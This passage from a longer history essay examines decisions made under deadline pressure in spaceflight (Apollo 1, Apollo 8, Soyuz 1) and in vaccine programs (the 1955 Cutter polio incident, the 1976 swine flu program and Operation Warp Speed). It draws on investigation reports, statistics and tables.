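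NASA did classify the spacecraft's altitude chamber tests as hazardous, because of the chamber. During those tests the cabin held pure oxygen above normal air pressure for a total of six hours and 15 minutes, two and a half times as long as on the pad. Nothing caught fire, which seemed to confirm that the cabin was safe.

The panel confirmed that NASA reissued 209 of the test plan's 275 pages at 5:30 p.m. on 26 January, the day before the test, and four more on the morning of the test. Many accounts say that NASA rewrote most of the plan, but fewer than 25 percent of the lines on the reissued pages had changed, and NASA had to reprint both sides of a sheet if either side changed. Only about 1 percent of the changes corrected technical errors. The panel found no evidence that the revisions contributed to the fire, but concluded that they arrived too late for the test team to study them properly.

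Safety staff had the authority to halt a test, and astronauts could refuse to enter a spacecraft they considered unsafe. Managers had overruled a safety engineer who saw the danger in the missile silo where oxygen built up, but at Kennedy nobody objected. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the review board, said he would have entered the cabin that day too.

Reviewing every procedure would have given the safety office a chance to notice the problem. The company that built the Titan rockets already did this, because it did not want to let the engineers running the tests decide what was hazardous. The safety office might still have missed the danger, since NASA had flown 16 crews in Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fire. But 16 flights were too few to rule out luck. Other organizations were making the same mistake. Within days of the Apollo fire, a fire in an oxygen-filled Air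 Force test chamber in Texas killed two airmen.

### How far the deadline was to blame

The *New York Times* and Senator William Fulbright blamed the deadline for the fire. The program did show signs of hurry. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished and issued another 623 afterward. Test teams worked around the clock and took off only Christmas and New Year's Day.

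Still, the most dangerous decisions had other causes. NASA had used pure oxygen since Mercury, and its engineers chose the inward-opening hatch to prevent a different accident. Borman attributed the fire to oversight, not negligence.

The deadline's influence is clearest in the choice of materials. In November 1967 Webb told the Senate committee that NASA had known about some of the redesigned spacecraft's improvements before the fire but could not have made them without a major change to the schedule. His example was removing as much combustible material as possible. Investigators found that less flammable substitutes had been available for many uses. Haste gave managers a reason to leave the hazard in place, though it probably did not create it.

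### The investigation and the repairs

NASA ran its own investigation of the fire, and six of the eight members of its final review board were NASA employees. The other two came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. The Air Force member, Colonel Charles Strang, had helped lead the investigation of the Titan II silo fire near Searcy. A North American engineer served briefly before NASA removed him from the board. Members of Congress criticized the board's lack of independence, but its findings were harsh. NASA published the report within weeks of its completion on 5 April 1967, whereas Britain kept its full report on the Windscale fire secret for three decades.

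The board's engineers also built a full-scale copy of the cabin, filled it with similar materials and set it on fire. The test fire closely matched the real one. Until then, designers had mostly tested materials one at a time, which could not show how fire would spread from one to another.

NASA then made these changes to the spacecraft:

- A single hatch that opened outward within seconds replaced the two inner layers.
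- Engineers removed much of the combustible material and separated what remained. They used a glass-based fabric instead of nylon in many places.
- On the pad, the cabin held 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen. The crew breathed pure oxygen through their suits, and the cabin changed over to low-pressure oxygen after launch.
- The crew had a fire extinguisher and an emergency oxygen supply.

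NASA chose the oxygen-nitrogen mixture in 1968, after more fire tests in a full-size cabin showed that pure oxygen on the pad was still too dangerous. Nitrogen can form bubbles in the blood if pressure drops quickly, but the crew's suits reduced that danger.

Managers classified all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous and required emergency training for launch pad workers. Classifying tests this way could still miss a danger that nobody had listed, so NASA also set up flight safety offices, at headquarters and its field centers, that did not report to the program they checked. These offices reviewed everything from design to flight, which brought NASA closer to the system safety approach the Air Force had developed for missiles. Congress added the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could warn NASA's administrator about hazards but could not stop a launch.

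### What the pause cost

The next Apollo crew flew on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. NASA had planned to launch Grissom's crew on 21 February 1967. In May 1967 it estimated the total cost of Apollo at $23.19 billion, up $472 million (about 2 percent), mostly because of the longer schedule.

NASA still met its deadline despite the pause. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 and returned to Earth four days later, with more than five months to spare. NASA had paused only its crewed flights, and work on the rest of the program continued. During the pause, it flew two uncrewed tests of the Saturn V and one of the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon. These and other parts of the program, such as the computers and training simulators, had also been running late. *Chariots for Apollo* concludes that the accident "bought time" for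 them to catch up.

Because of the fire, the builders of the lunar module also replaced flammable materials, which added three or four months to a schedule that was already slipping. Without the fire, NASA might have landed on the Moon somewhat earlier, or it might have lost a crew to a fire in space, where investigators would have had much less evidence to study.

In 1967 nobody knew that NASA would still meet the deadline. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences wrote that a delay into the next decade would be "regrettable" but that safety had to come before the target date. The committee also defended the date as a way to keep a huge program organized. Senators Brooke and Percy called the goal "more incentive than directive" and wanted NASA to feel free to miss it.

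### The decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon

By August 1968 it was clear that the lunar module would not be ready for Apollo 8, which was supposed to test it in Earth orbit. George Low, who had replaced Shea, proposed sending the crew to orbit the Moon without it. This would test navigation, communication and the flight home, and keep a landing in 1969 within reach. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to try to send people around the Moon soon. In September an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5, flew around the Moon and returned to Earth.

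The Saturn V had flown only twice, and the second flight, Apollo 6, had gone badly in April. The rocket shook along its length, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers reduced the shaking by adding helium to the propellant lines, where it acted as a cushion. They traced the engine failures to small fuel lines that broke under vibration. Ground tests had missed the weakness because air condensed on the cold lines and damped the vibration. The lines broke when engineers tested them in a vacuum chamber, and the engineers redesigned them.

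Apollo 8 had two other serious risks. Only one engine could bring the crew out of lunar orbit, and there was no lunar module to serve as a lifeboat. Webb was shocked by the proposal at first. Managers handled it by preparing for the Moon flight while leaving themselves several chances to cancel it:

1. They waited for the October flight, Apollo 7, to test the redesigned spacecraft and its main engine in Earth orbit, and announced the decision in November.
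2. After launch, the crew and ground controllers checked the spacecraft in Earth orbit before sending it toward the Moon.
3. The outward path would have carried the crew around the Moon and back toward Earth if they had decided not to enter orbit.

Once in lunar orbit, the crew depended on the engine. Its builders had duplicated important parts and chosen propellants that ignite on contact with each other, a property that also made the R-16 dangerous to the people around it. Borman, James Lovell and William Anders left on 21 December 1968, circled the Moon ten times and landed safely on 27 December.

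Apollo 8's success does not show that the risk was small. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using the lunar module's engine, power and oxygen. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so the same failure on the way to the Moon would almost certainly have killed its crew. Whether the flight was worth the risk depends partly on the value of reaching the Moon by 1969, since a Soviet success would have damaged American prestige but killed no one. However, NASA handled the risk much better than it had in the pad test, because managers and astronauts had identified the main dangers, tested remedies for the known faults and agreed on when to turn back.

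### Soyuz 1

Three months after the Apollo fire, on 23 April 1967, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. All three earlier uncrewed tests had gone wrong. The first spacecraft went out of control in orbit. The second was still on the pad when its rocket caught fire and exploded. The third came back with a hole burned in its heat shield. Soviet managers went ahead anyway, planning for Komarov to dock with a second spacecraft carrying three people.

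*Chariots for Apollo* describes the flight as Western writers understood it in the 1970s. The spacecraft began to tumble, and Komarov used so much fuel trying to control it that he had to delay his landing by one orbit. His parachute lines then tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. Diaries and memoirs from the Soviet program have since revealed some of the technical faults. One of two solar panels failed to open, which left the spacecraft short of power, and steering sensors malfunctioned. Managers canceled the second launch. During the descent, the main parachute stuck in its container, and the reserve tangled with the small parachute that should have pulled the main one out. Engineers later found that the second spacecraft probably had the same parachute fault, so canceling its launch may have saved three lives.

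The reason the parachute stuck is less certain. The official investigation blamed pressure on the container and too little pull from the small parachute. The rocket designer Boris Chertok later described another possible cause, that workers had accidentally left a sticky coating inside the container during manufacturing.

Engineers knew about many faults in the spacecraft before the flight, and Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, was Komarov's backup. A more dramatic version of the story rests mainly on one former security officer's recollections, published decades later. In that version, Gagarin tried to stop the flight with a memo listing 203 faults, and Komarov flew only because refusing would have sent Gagarin to die instead. American listeners also supposedly heard Komarov cursing the spacecraft's builders as he fell, but no known recording supports this, and he sounds calm in the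 surviving transcripts of his last exchanges with the ground. Participants also recalled political pressure to fly soon, which is plausible, though it is hard to tell how much it affected the decision.

The Soviet Union did not launch another crew until October 1968, about 18 months later. In the meantime it flew several uncrewed Soyuz missions, including the successful test flights it had lacked before Komarov's launch.

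## The polio vaccine of 1955 and the swine flu vaccine of 1976

A vaccination campaign reaches millions of healthy people, many of them children, whereas the Apollo and Soyuz crews were a few professionals who knew that spaceflight was dangerous. Even a vaccine fault that harms one person in 10,000 can injure hundreds. American health officials rushed out a polio vaccine in 1955 and a swine flu vaccine in 1976, and had to halt both campaigns within three months.

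Polio is a viral infection that usually passes unnoticed but sometimes destroys the nerves that control the muscles. In 1954, an average epidemic year, about 50 of every 100,000 children aged five to nine in the vaccine's trial areas developed paralytic polio, according to *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, a 1956 study by the government statisticians Cornfield, Halperin and Moore.

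### The 1954 field trial

A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for a trial of the vaccine that Jonas Salk had developed in Pittsburgh. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan agreed to lead the study only if the foundation did not interfere, which gave the trial independent oversight.

According to Meier's *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, well over a million children took part in the polio vaccine trial. In some areas, each volunteer received either the vaccine or a placebo injection of salt water at random, and neither the children nor the doctors who examined them knew which. In the "observed" areas, second graders whose parents agreed got the vaccine, and researchers compared them with all the first and third graders.

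| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas, vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas, salt water | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Observed areas, vaccine | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Observed areas, first and third graders | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

The vaccine reduced paralysis by about 70 percent in the placebo areas. The estimate was lower in the observed areas, probably because volunteers differed from other children. A survey in *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* found that families who took part differed from those who did not in income and attitudes to health. Children from better-off homes were less likely to have been exposed to the virus as infants, so they had less immunity.

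The trial was also good evidence of safety. Paralytic cases were not unusually common among vaccinated children in the four weeks after their injections. But this evidence applied only to the vaccine used in the trial, and the vaccine that went on sale a year later was different.

### What changed between the trial and the sale

Francis announced the results on 12 April 1955. The same day, government advisers unanimously recommended approval, and the health secretary then licensed six manufacturers.

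The fast licensing was less reckless than it sounds. In August 1954 the foundation had risked money on an order for up to 27 million cubic centimeters (cc) of vaccine, at about 1 cc per dose, so that companies would keep producing while Francis analyzed the data. The government's Laboratory of Biologics Control had been reviewing the companies' records since January. But officials cut the safeguard of testing each lot.

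For the trial, the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's and the government's each had to test every lot for live virus. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that of the first six lots the government tested in 1954, two contained live virus, and another two failed the manufacturer's own tests. The foundation's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks while Salk tried commercially made vaccine on some 7,500 children. They then used vaccine from only two companies, Parke-Davis and Eli Lilly.

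In 1955 the government released most lots after reading the manufacturers' records. It finished its own cell culture tests on about half of them and its monkey tests on only six. The records left out lots that the companies had thrown away, so a reviewer couldn't tell a factory that always succeeded from one that often failed. Manufacturers had also removed a preservative that weakened the vaccine, which made it technically a new product. One of the newly licensed companies, Cutter Laboratories in California, had supplied no vaccine to the trial.

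### Why the straight line failed

Manufacturers grew the virus in monkey kidney cells, filtered out the debris, added formaldehyde and kept the liquid at 37°C for at least six days. Formaldehyde reacts with the virus's proteins and genetic material. This stops the virus from multiplying but leaves enough of its structure intact for the immune system to learn to recognize it.

Salk could measure the live virus only for the first two or three days, after which too little remained. On a logarithmic scale the results fell along a straight line, so formaldehyde destroyed the same fraction of the virus every hour. In a typical example, each cc starts with 2 million infectious units and has two left after two and a half days. If the line continues, by day six there is one unit in 125 million cc, about twelve times the volume of all the vaccine released that April. Salk wrote that treating the virus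 for three times as long as it took to reach the limit of measurement "guarantees absolute safety".

The line keeps falling only if formaldehyde can reach every virus particle equally well. Suppose debris shields one infectious unit in 100 million. For two and a half days, the measurements look the same as they would without shielding, because the shielded virus is too scarce to notice. Then the curve flattens at one live unit in every 50 cc, and more time in formaldehyde doesn't lower it further.

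Cornfield and colleagues worked through a similar case and also checked production records. Of one manufacturer's 104 single-strain batches, 12 still contained live virus when the treatment should have been complete. Measurements from the first three days looked no different for those 12 than for 17 batches that had passed, so nobody could have used them to predict which batches would be dangerous.

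Filtration was supposed to remove the debris. Salk had used dense asbestos pads, while Cutter used glass filters, which let more through. Proteins then clumped together and protected the virus, as Roos explains in an article for History.com. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), the Swedish virologist Sven Gard had also cautioned against relying on the method.

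People argued publicly over whether Cutter or the method was to blame. The Nobel laureate Wendell Stanley testified that he had often seen virus depart from Salk's line, and called the tests of early 1955 "grossly inadequate", according to Time's *Cutter in Court*. Other companies had also found live virus after treatment, so the method was less predictable than Salk believed. But most of them kept it out of the vaccine they sold, which suggests Cutter's production was worse than average.

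### How a contaminated batch passes its test

A safety test uses up the vaccine it examines, so testers can check only a sample. If a batch contained five live virus particles per 1,000 cc, about one child in 200 would receive a live particle. A 500 cc sample would contain 2.5 particles on average, but because the particles are scattered at random, some samples would contain none.

If there are *m* particles per cc and the tester samples *v* cc, the chance of finding none is e^(−*mv*). Here *mv* is 0.005 × 500, or 2.5, so the batch has about an 8 percent chance of passing. With a 100 cc sample, the chance would be 61 percent.

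Suppose a factory makes 25 such batches, discards the 23 that fail and submits the two that pass. Those two are as contaminated as the rest, which is why the missing records mattered so much. Cornfield and colleagues proposed releasing a batch only if it belonged to an unbroken run of passes, so that the factory would be judged as well as the batch. If testers took 4,500 cc from each batch, 20 passes in a row would give about 99 percent confidence that no more than five doses in 100,000 contained live virus.

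The calculation assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the test always detects a single particle. Electron microscope pictures suggested that only one polio particle in 30 to 60 starts an infection in cell culture. To protect children, the test must be at least as sensitive as a child. After the accident, laboratories retested 16 of Cutter's 17 lots with cell cultures and monkeys. All six lots that had caused an excess of polio tested positive, as did two that had not. More thorough testing before release would probably have prevented most of the harm.

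### The Cutter cases

People received about 405,000 injections of Cutter vaccine. *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, October 1955) counted the resulting cases.

| Who fell ill | Cases | Paralytic | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 |
| Their families | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Others in the community | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 |

That is 39 paralytic cases for every 100,000 injections, most of them in people who had never had the vaccine. Nearly half of the 204 cases came from one production batch, which supplied only 73,000 injections. By late May, nearly five million people had received vaccine from the other manufacturers. Of these, 19 had developed paralytic polio within a month, about as many as officials would expect by coincidence. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) later raised the Cutter total to over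 250 cases.

Nobody counted the infections that caused only mild illness or none. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, says that 120,000 children received live virus and 70,000 fell mildly ill, while *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives 220,000 infections. A study of Louisiana households estimated one paralytic case for every 710 infections by mouth. At that rate, the 97 paralyzed family members and neighbors would imply roughly 69,000 infections among people who had not been vaccinated. Estimates in the tens or hundreds of thousands are therefore plausible, but no one can be much more precise.

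### Tracing the source

On 25 April the Public Health Service learned of a paralyzed child in Chicago who had received Cutter vaccine about a week earlier. Five more cases came in from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company notified all its distributors within an hour.

Two details suggested that the six cases among hundreds of thousands of children were more than a coincidence. Some of those areas had little other polio, and paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. Investigators later found this pattern in about two-thirds of the vaccinated paralytic cases, close to the 72 percent in monkeys injected with live virus.

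Investigators also considered whether the injections had merely triggered paralysis in children who already carried polio. If so, the extra cases should have appeared where polio was spreading, such as the South, where many children had received Lilly's vaccine. Instead, they appeared in Idaho, where investigators had seen no other polio.

The new surveillance unit could soon forecast the outbreak. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, by Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, reports that some epidemiologists used the dates of the first six cases to predict 100 to 500 cases among vaccinated children; there were 79. In mid-May they predicted at least 100 cases in families and were almost exactly right.

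The government took longer to stop the use of other manufacturers' vaccines. On 30 April outside experts advised continuing to use them. At a meeting on 5 and 6 May, the companies described the lots they had discarded, and a panel suggested a pause. The Surgeon General suspended the whole program on 7 May. The information that persuaded the panel had been in company files all along, and officials could have asked for it before licensing the vaccines.

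### The price of the pause, and a verdict without negligence

Officials began clearing vaccine again on 13 May and adopted stricter rules on 26 May. By 1956 manufacturers had to test two 500 cc samples of each virus strain and 1,500 cc of the final mixture. A batch with five live virus particles per 1,000 cc in both the strains and the mixture would pass every test about four times in a million. The rules also became legally binding. The government created a larger regulator, the Division of Biologics Standards, and assigned a scientist to each of the six manufacturers' plants. From 26 May to the end of 1955, it released 37.5 million cc of vaccine with no known link to further cases.

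The delay also left children unprotected. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that 6.5 million had been vaccinated instead of a planned 20 million. In upstate New York that summer and fall, paralytic polio struck 4 of every 100,000 vaccinated children and 21 of every 100,000 unvaccinated ones. If the vaccine explains the whole difference, there were about 170 extra paralytic cases for every million children who missed it. Cutter's vaccine had caused about 390 per million injections, so the pause was justified if other manufacturers' vaccines were likely to have a similar fault. A long pause, though, would have done great harm.

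Injured families sued Cutter, and the first trial began in Oakland on 22 November 1957 (Offit, 2006, *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine*). The Surgeon General had found no evidence that the company had deliberately taken shortcuts. In January 1958 the jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay, because selling the vaccine implied a promise that it was safe. The verdict gave injured children a way to get compensation. It also meant that a company could follow every government rule and still be liable, which insurers remembered in 1976.

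### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In early 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey with about 19,000 people. Most of the sick soldiers had an ordinary strain, but laboratories found a few infected with a virus related to one that circulates in pigs. According to Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, the finding caused alarm because scientists thought this virus descended from the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, and many believed flu pandemics came in cycles.

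Blood tests showed that about 200 young men had caught the virus. One soldier died, but most cases were mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the scientist who then directed the government's infectious disease institute. Investigators found no outbreak outside the base.

David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended making enough vaccine for everyone and starting vaccinations as soon as possible. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on 24 March, with Salk beside him. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review commissioned by the next health secretary, reports that scientists put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent. They regarded these numbers as personal guesses and kept them to themselves, so Ford heard only that a pandemic was possible.

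### The government takes on the liability

Manufacturers produced the swine flu vaccine during the spring and summer of 1976, but their insurers refused to cover it. The insurers mostly feared the cost of defending lawsuits. If some 200 million people were vaccinated, many would fall ill by coincidence and blame the injection. Without insurance, the companies would not release the vaccine.

Congress resisted until early August, when a mysterious pneumonia killed American Legion members who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. Tests soon ruled out swine flu, but the scare had made Congress more willing to act. Under the law that Ford signed on 12 August, people injured by the vaccine could sue only the federal government, which could then recover the damages from a negligent company.

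This arrangement protected patients better than leaving them to sue an uninsured company. It only partly weakened the manufacturers' incentive to look for faults, because negligence could still cost them money. But when Congress learned that insurers considered the program a bad risk, it changed who paid without asking whether everyone still needed the vaccine.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome and the halt

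Vaccinations began on 1 October. In late November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. Between 3 and 10 percent of patients die, and a fifth still cannot walk after six months.

The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, in roughly one or two people per 100,000 each year. Officials had to decide whether the vaccine was causing cases or doctors were finding more because they were looking harder. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), by Sencer and Millar, two of the program's leaders, reports that most experts concluded the increase was real. The government halted the program on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated.

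*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the original estimate that vaccination multiplied the risk by 7.6, or added about ten cases per million vaccinations, which is roughly 430 extra cases among 43 million people. In 1984 Alexander Langmuir, who had run the polio surveillance in 1955, reanalyzed the records with colleagues and found that the risk of severe cases was about four to eight times normal in the six weeks after vaccination. In 1991 another team checked patients' records in Michigan and Minnesota and found about a sevenfold risk. Both studies supported the link, though nobody has established how the vaccine caused the syndrome. Studies of later flu vaccines have given conflicting results, and health departments now watch for the syndrome during large campaigns, as New York's did in 2009.

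Testing before release could hardly have revealed the problem. One clinical trial gave an early version of the vaccine to 3,000 people. At one extra case per 100,000, there was about a 97 percent chance that a trial of that size would include no extra cases. Even a trial as large as the one in 1954 would have produced only about four. Monitoring after release was the only realistic safeguard, and it detected the problem in 1976.

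### A program with no point for reconsidering

Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials made the mistake of deciding too much in March. Officials had to order vaccine at once, because manufacturers needed months to grow it in eggs, but they could have decided later whether to inject it. Sencer's proposal combined the two decisions. Making and storing the vaccine would have risked money on doses that might never be used, while injecting it exposed healthy people to a side effect too rare for any trial to detect.

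Russell Alexander, a member of Sencer's advisory committee, had asked when officials should switch from vaccinating people to storing the vaccine. Nobody gave a clear answer. The General Accounting Office later recommended that programs based on very limited evidence should set dates for formal review. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg also want officials to write down their assumptions at the start and state what new evidence would change their minds, since a review without such a test can easily become a progress report.

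The best argument against storing the vaccine was that flu spreads quickly and immunity takes about two weeks to develop. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the program, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The program's pace partly supports him, because it took eleven weeks to vaccinate about a fifth of the population. If swine flu had returned in October, a campaign that began then would have reached many people too late. Sencer and Millar add that, in a real pandemic, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

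The case for hurrying the swine flu vaccine was stronger in March 1976 than in October. Polio had returned every summer, so in 1955 doctors could estimate how many children a month's delay would paralyze. The case for hurrying in 1976 depended on a virus that had appeared at one Army base. By the time vaccinations began, almost eight months had passed without another outbreak, including a winter in the Southern Hemisphere. Officials had never said how many months without an outbreak would be enough to change the plan.

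## Covid-19 vaccines and Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021

Unlike swine flu in 1976, Covid-19 was already spreading around the world when the American vaccine program began. On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments. The program aimed for 300 million doses, the first by January 2021, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, GAO reports. Health workers gave the first US injections outside a trial on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists read the virus's genetic code. By early February 2021, the country had reported about 449,000 Covid-19 deaths.

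### Where the time was saved

GAO sent questionnaires to the six companies in the program and compared their work with the usual sequence of steps.

| Step | Normal practice | Covid-19 vaccines | How they saved time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Often years | Weeks | Prior research |
| Animal studies | Finished before human trials | Some still running during human trials at three or more companies | Prior research and overlap |
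| Trial phases | Mostly one after another | Every phase 3 trial began before phase 1 ended | Overlapping phases |
| Company review between phases 2 and 3 | About 6 months at one company | 3 weeks at the same company | Faster review |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials | Spending at risk |
| Safety follow-up before the decision | At least 6 months | A median of 2 months | Shorter follow-up |
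| Government decision | Often 10 months or more | About 3 weeks | Faster review |

Prior research probably saved the most time. Moderna, and Pfizer with its partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. Their vaccines get the body's cells to make the coronavirus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognize. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca put similar instructions into an adenovirus, a cold virus altered so that it cannot multiply. With either method, only the instructions change from one disease to the next, so companies could reuse earlier safety data. One company already had more than ten animal toxicity studies of vaccines made the same way. None of the six vaccines required growing the coronavirus, so a factory could not leave live coronavirus in the product, as Cutter had done with polio virus in 1955.

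Neither method had yet produced a vaccine licensed in the United States, so the government also backed two vaccines of an older type.

Overlapping the trial phases was a mild form of concurrency. More volunteers received a vaccine before researchers had finished studying the first volunteers, but nobody outside the trials did. All six companies still collected early safety results from a small group before starting a large trial. One company told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the lowest effective dose and might be giving people more than they needed.

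The companies did not shrink the final trials. They also could not shorten the three or four weeks between doses, or speed up the wait for enough volunteers to catch Covid-19. That wait was short mainly because the virus was spreading fast. Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases, 162 of them in people who had received a placebo.

### Data boards and pauses

Pfizer's and Johnson & Johnson's main trials each had about 44,000 participants, and Moderna's had about 30,000. An independent board of scientists could see which group was falling ill and recommend stopping the trial. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, appointed one board for the trials it helped to fund, and Pfizer had its own committee of outside experts.

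The board for the government-funded trials showed its independence in March 2021, after AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79 percent effective. The board complained that the company might have used outdated data, and the government made the complaint public. Within days AstraZeneca published a lower figure of 76 percent.

Companies also paused trials when volunteers fell ill for unknown reasons. AstraZeneca paused its trials on 6 September 2020 after a British volunteer developed symptoms of an inflamed spinal cord. British regulators let the British trial restart within a week, but the American trial stayed paused until 23 October. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial on 12 October because a 25-year-old man had a blood clot in his brain, and restarted it 11 days later after investigators found no clear cause. Doctors later recognized his illness as an early case of the clotting syndrome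 that halted use of the vaccine across the United States in April 2021. The pause was a sensible precaution, but investigators could conclude very little from a single case.

### The two-month rule

In an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can temporarily authorize a vaccine before granting it a full license. In September 2020, the agency drafted guidance on the evidence it would want for Covid-19 vaccines. Companies would have to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months or more after the last dose. GBH (2020) reported that the FDA also wanted at least five severe Covid-19 cases in the placebo group, which would help show whether the vaccine prevented severe illness or made it worse. According to TechTarget's *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*, the agency also asked for safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people.

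Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that the two-month rule took into account how quickly a vaccine might reach millions of healthy people. Most harmful reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks, as the extra Guillain-Barré cases did in 1976. The New York Times reported that FDA officials told the White House two months would also show whether protection faded quickly.

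The rule made it very unlikely that the FDA could authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November, the timeline President Trump had promised. On 23 September Trump told reporters, "We may or may not approve it." The same day his chief of staff, Mark Meadows, angrily called FDA head Stephen Hahn, Deccan Herald reports. Meadows argued that the FDA was changing the rules in the middle of the trials, according to EcoWatch. This was not a fair objection, because the companies already planned to follow volunteers for much longer than two months and did not need to redesign their studies. A senior official told the Associated Press that the White House had blocked the guidance because it saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, but two other officials told reporters that the guidance had only been under review.

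On 6 October the FDA published the standard anyway, at the end of a document for a meeting of its outside advisers (Zimmer and Weiland, 2020). The formal guidance came out a few hours later. Trump called it "Just another political hit job!" in a tweet (Roll Call, 2020).

The companies had made the two-month follow-up guidance harder to overturn. On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine makers, including the four whose vaccines were furthest along, had promised to apply only after a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA. The pledge was unenforceable and specified no length of follow-up, but Moderna then agreed to wait until at least late November to apply so that it would meet the two-month standard. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote that the company would never discuss the guidance with the White House, Fierce Pharma (2020) reported. The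 guidance was not legally binding either, but a company that ignored it would have faced the FDA's advisers without the data they expected.

### Contamination in Baltimore

Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca hired Emergent BioSolutions to produce vaccine at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. Federal inspectors had found poorly trained staff and weak protection against mix-ups there in April 2020, but the government still awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May. The fullest account is the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). House Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which blames the Trump administration for the contract, but much of its evidence comes from the companies' own emails. In June 2020 Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote that saying the company's quality systems had room to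 improve was "a huge understatement". Commercial production began in late July, before Emergent had corrected all the faults.

Microbes ruined several batches that autumn. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees took yellow warning tags off two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine that had a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. A consultant for Emergent concluded that employees had removed the tags "to avoid drawing attention".

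On 5 March a Johnson & Johnson test flagged a batch that turned out to contain material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. Emergent told AstraZeneca and the government three weeks later. In April the government ended AstraZeneca production at the plant and paused Johnson & Johnson's. The FDA allowed work to resume in late July, although it still had concerns about training, equipment and decontamination. None of the vaccine the plant made after that was usable, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022).

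In all, the plant made enough material for about 705 million doses. Roughly 525 million of these were wasted, including 60 million that expired in quarantine, and the FDA released the other 180 million after testing. No contaminated doses reached the public, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. Spending at risk therefore protected patients as intended, but the wasted doses were more than a financial loss because much of the world was short of vaccine in 2021. Peter Marks, the FDA's vaccine chief, told the investigators "Shame on us" for assuming that an experienced manufacturer could do the work well.

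### Lost comparisons and missing patients

After the first authorizations, Pfizer and Moderna began telling volunteers which injection they had received and offering the vaccine to the placebo group. Leaving those people unprotected during the winter wave would have been hard to justify. Steven Goodman of Stanford University had suggested a compromise to the FDA's advisers: give placebo recipients the vaccine and vaccine recipients the placebo, without anyone knowing which they had received first. Researchers could then have compared people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late. The companies considered this too burdensome. By mid-April 2021 nearly all of Moderna's placebo group had received the vaccine, and researchers had lost their best way to learn how long protection lasted and whether any harm appeared late.

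GAO reviewed the plans for four of the vaccine trials and found that they mostly enrolled healthy adults and excluded children, pregnant women and people with certain illnesses. This is common in early vaccine trials, but it meant that pregnant health workers had to decide whether to get vaccinated without trial results for pregnant women.

The Pfizer and Moderna trials had excluded people with a history of severe allergic reactions to vaccines, and such reactions appeared soon after the vaccination campaign began. By January 2021 American monitors had recorded 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. More than 70 percent began within 15 minutes of the injection, so keeping people at the clinic briefly afterward was an effective safeguard.

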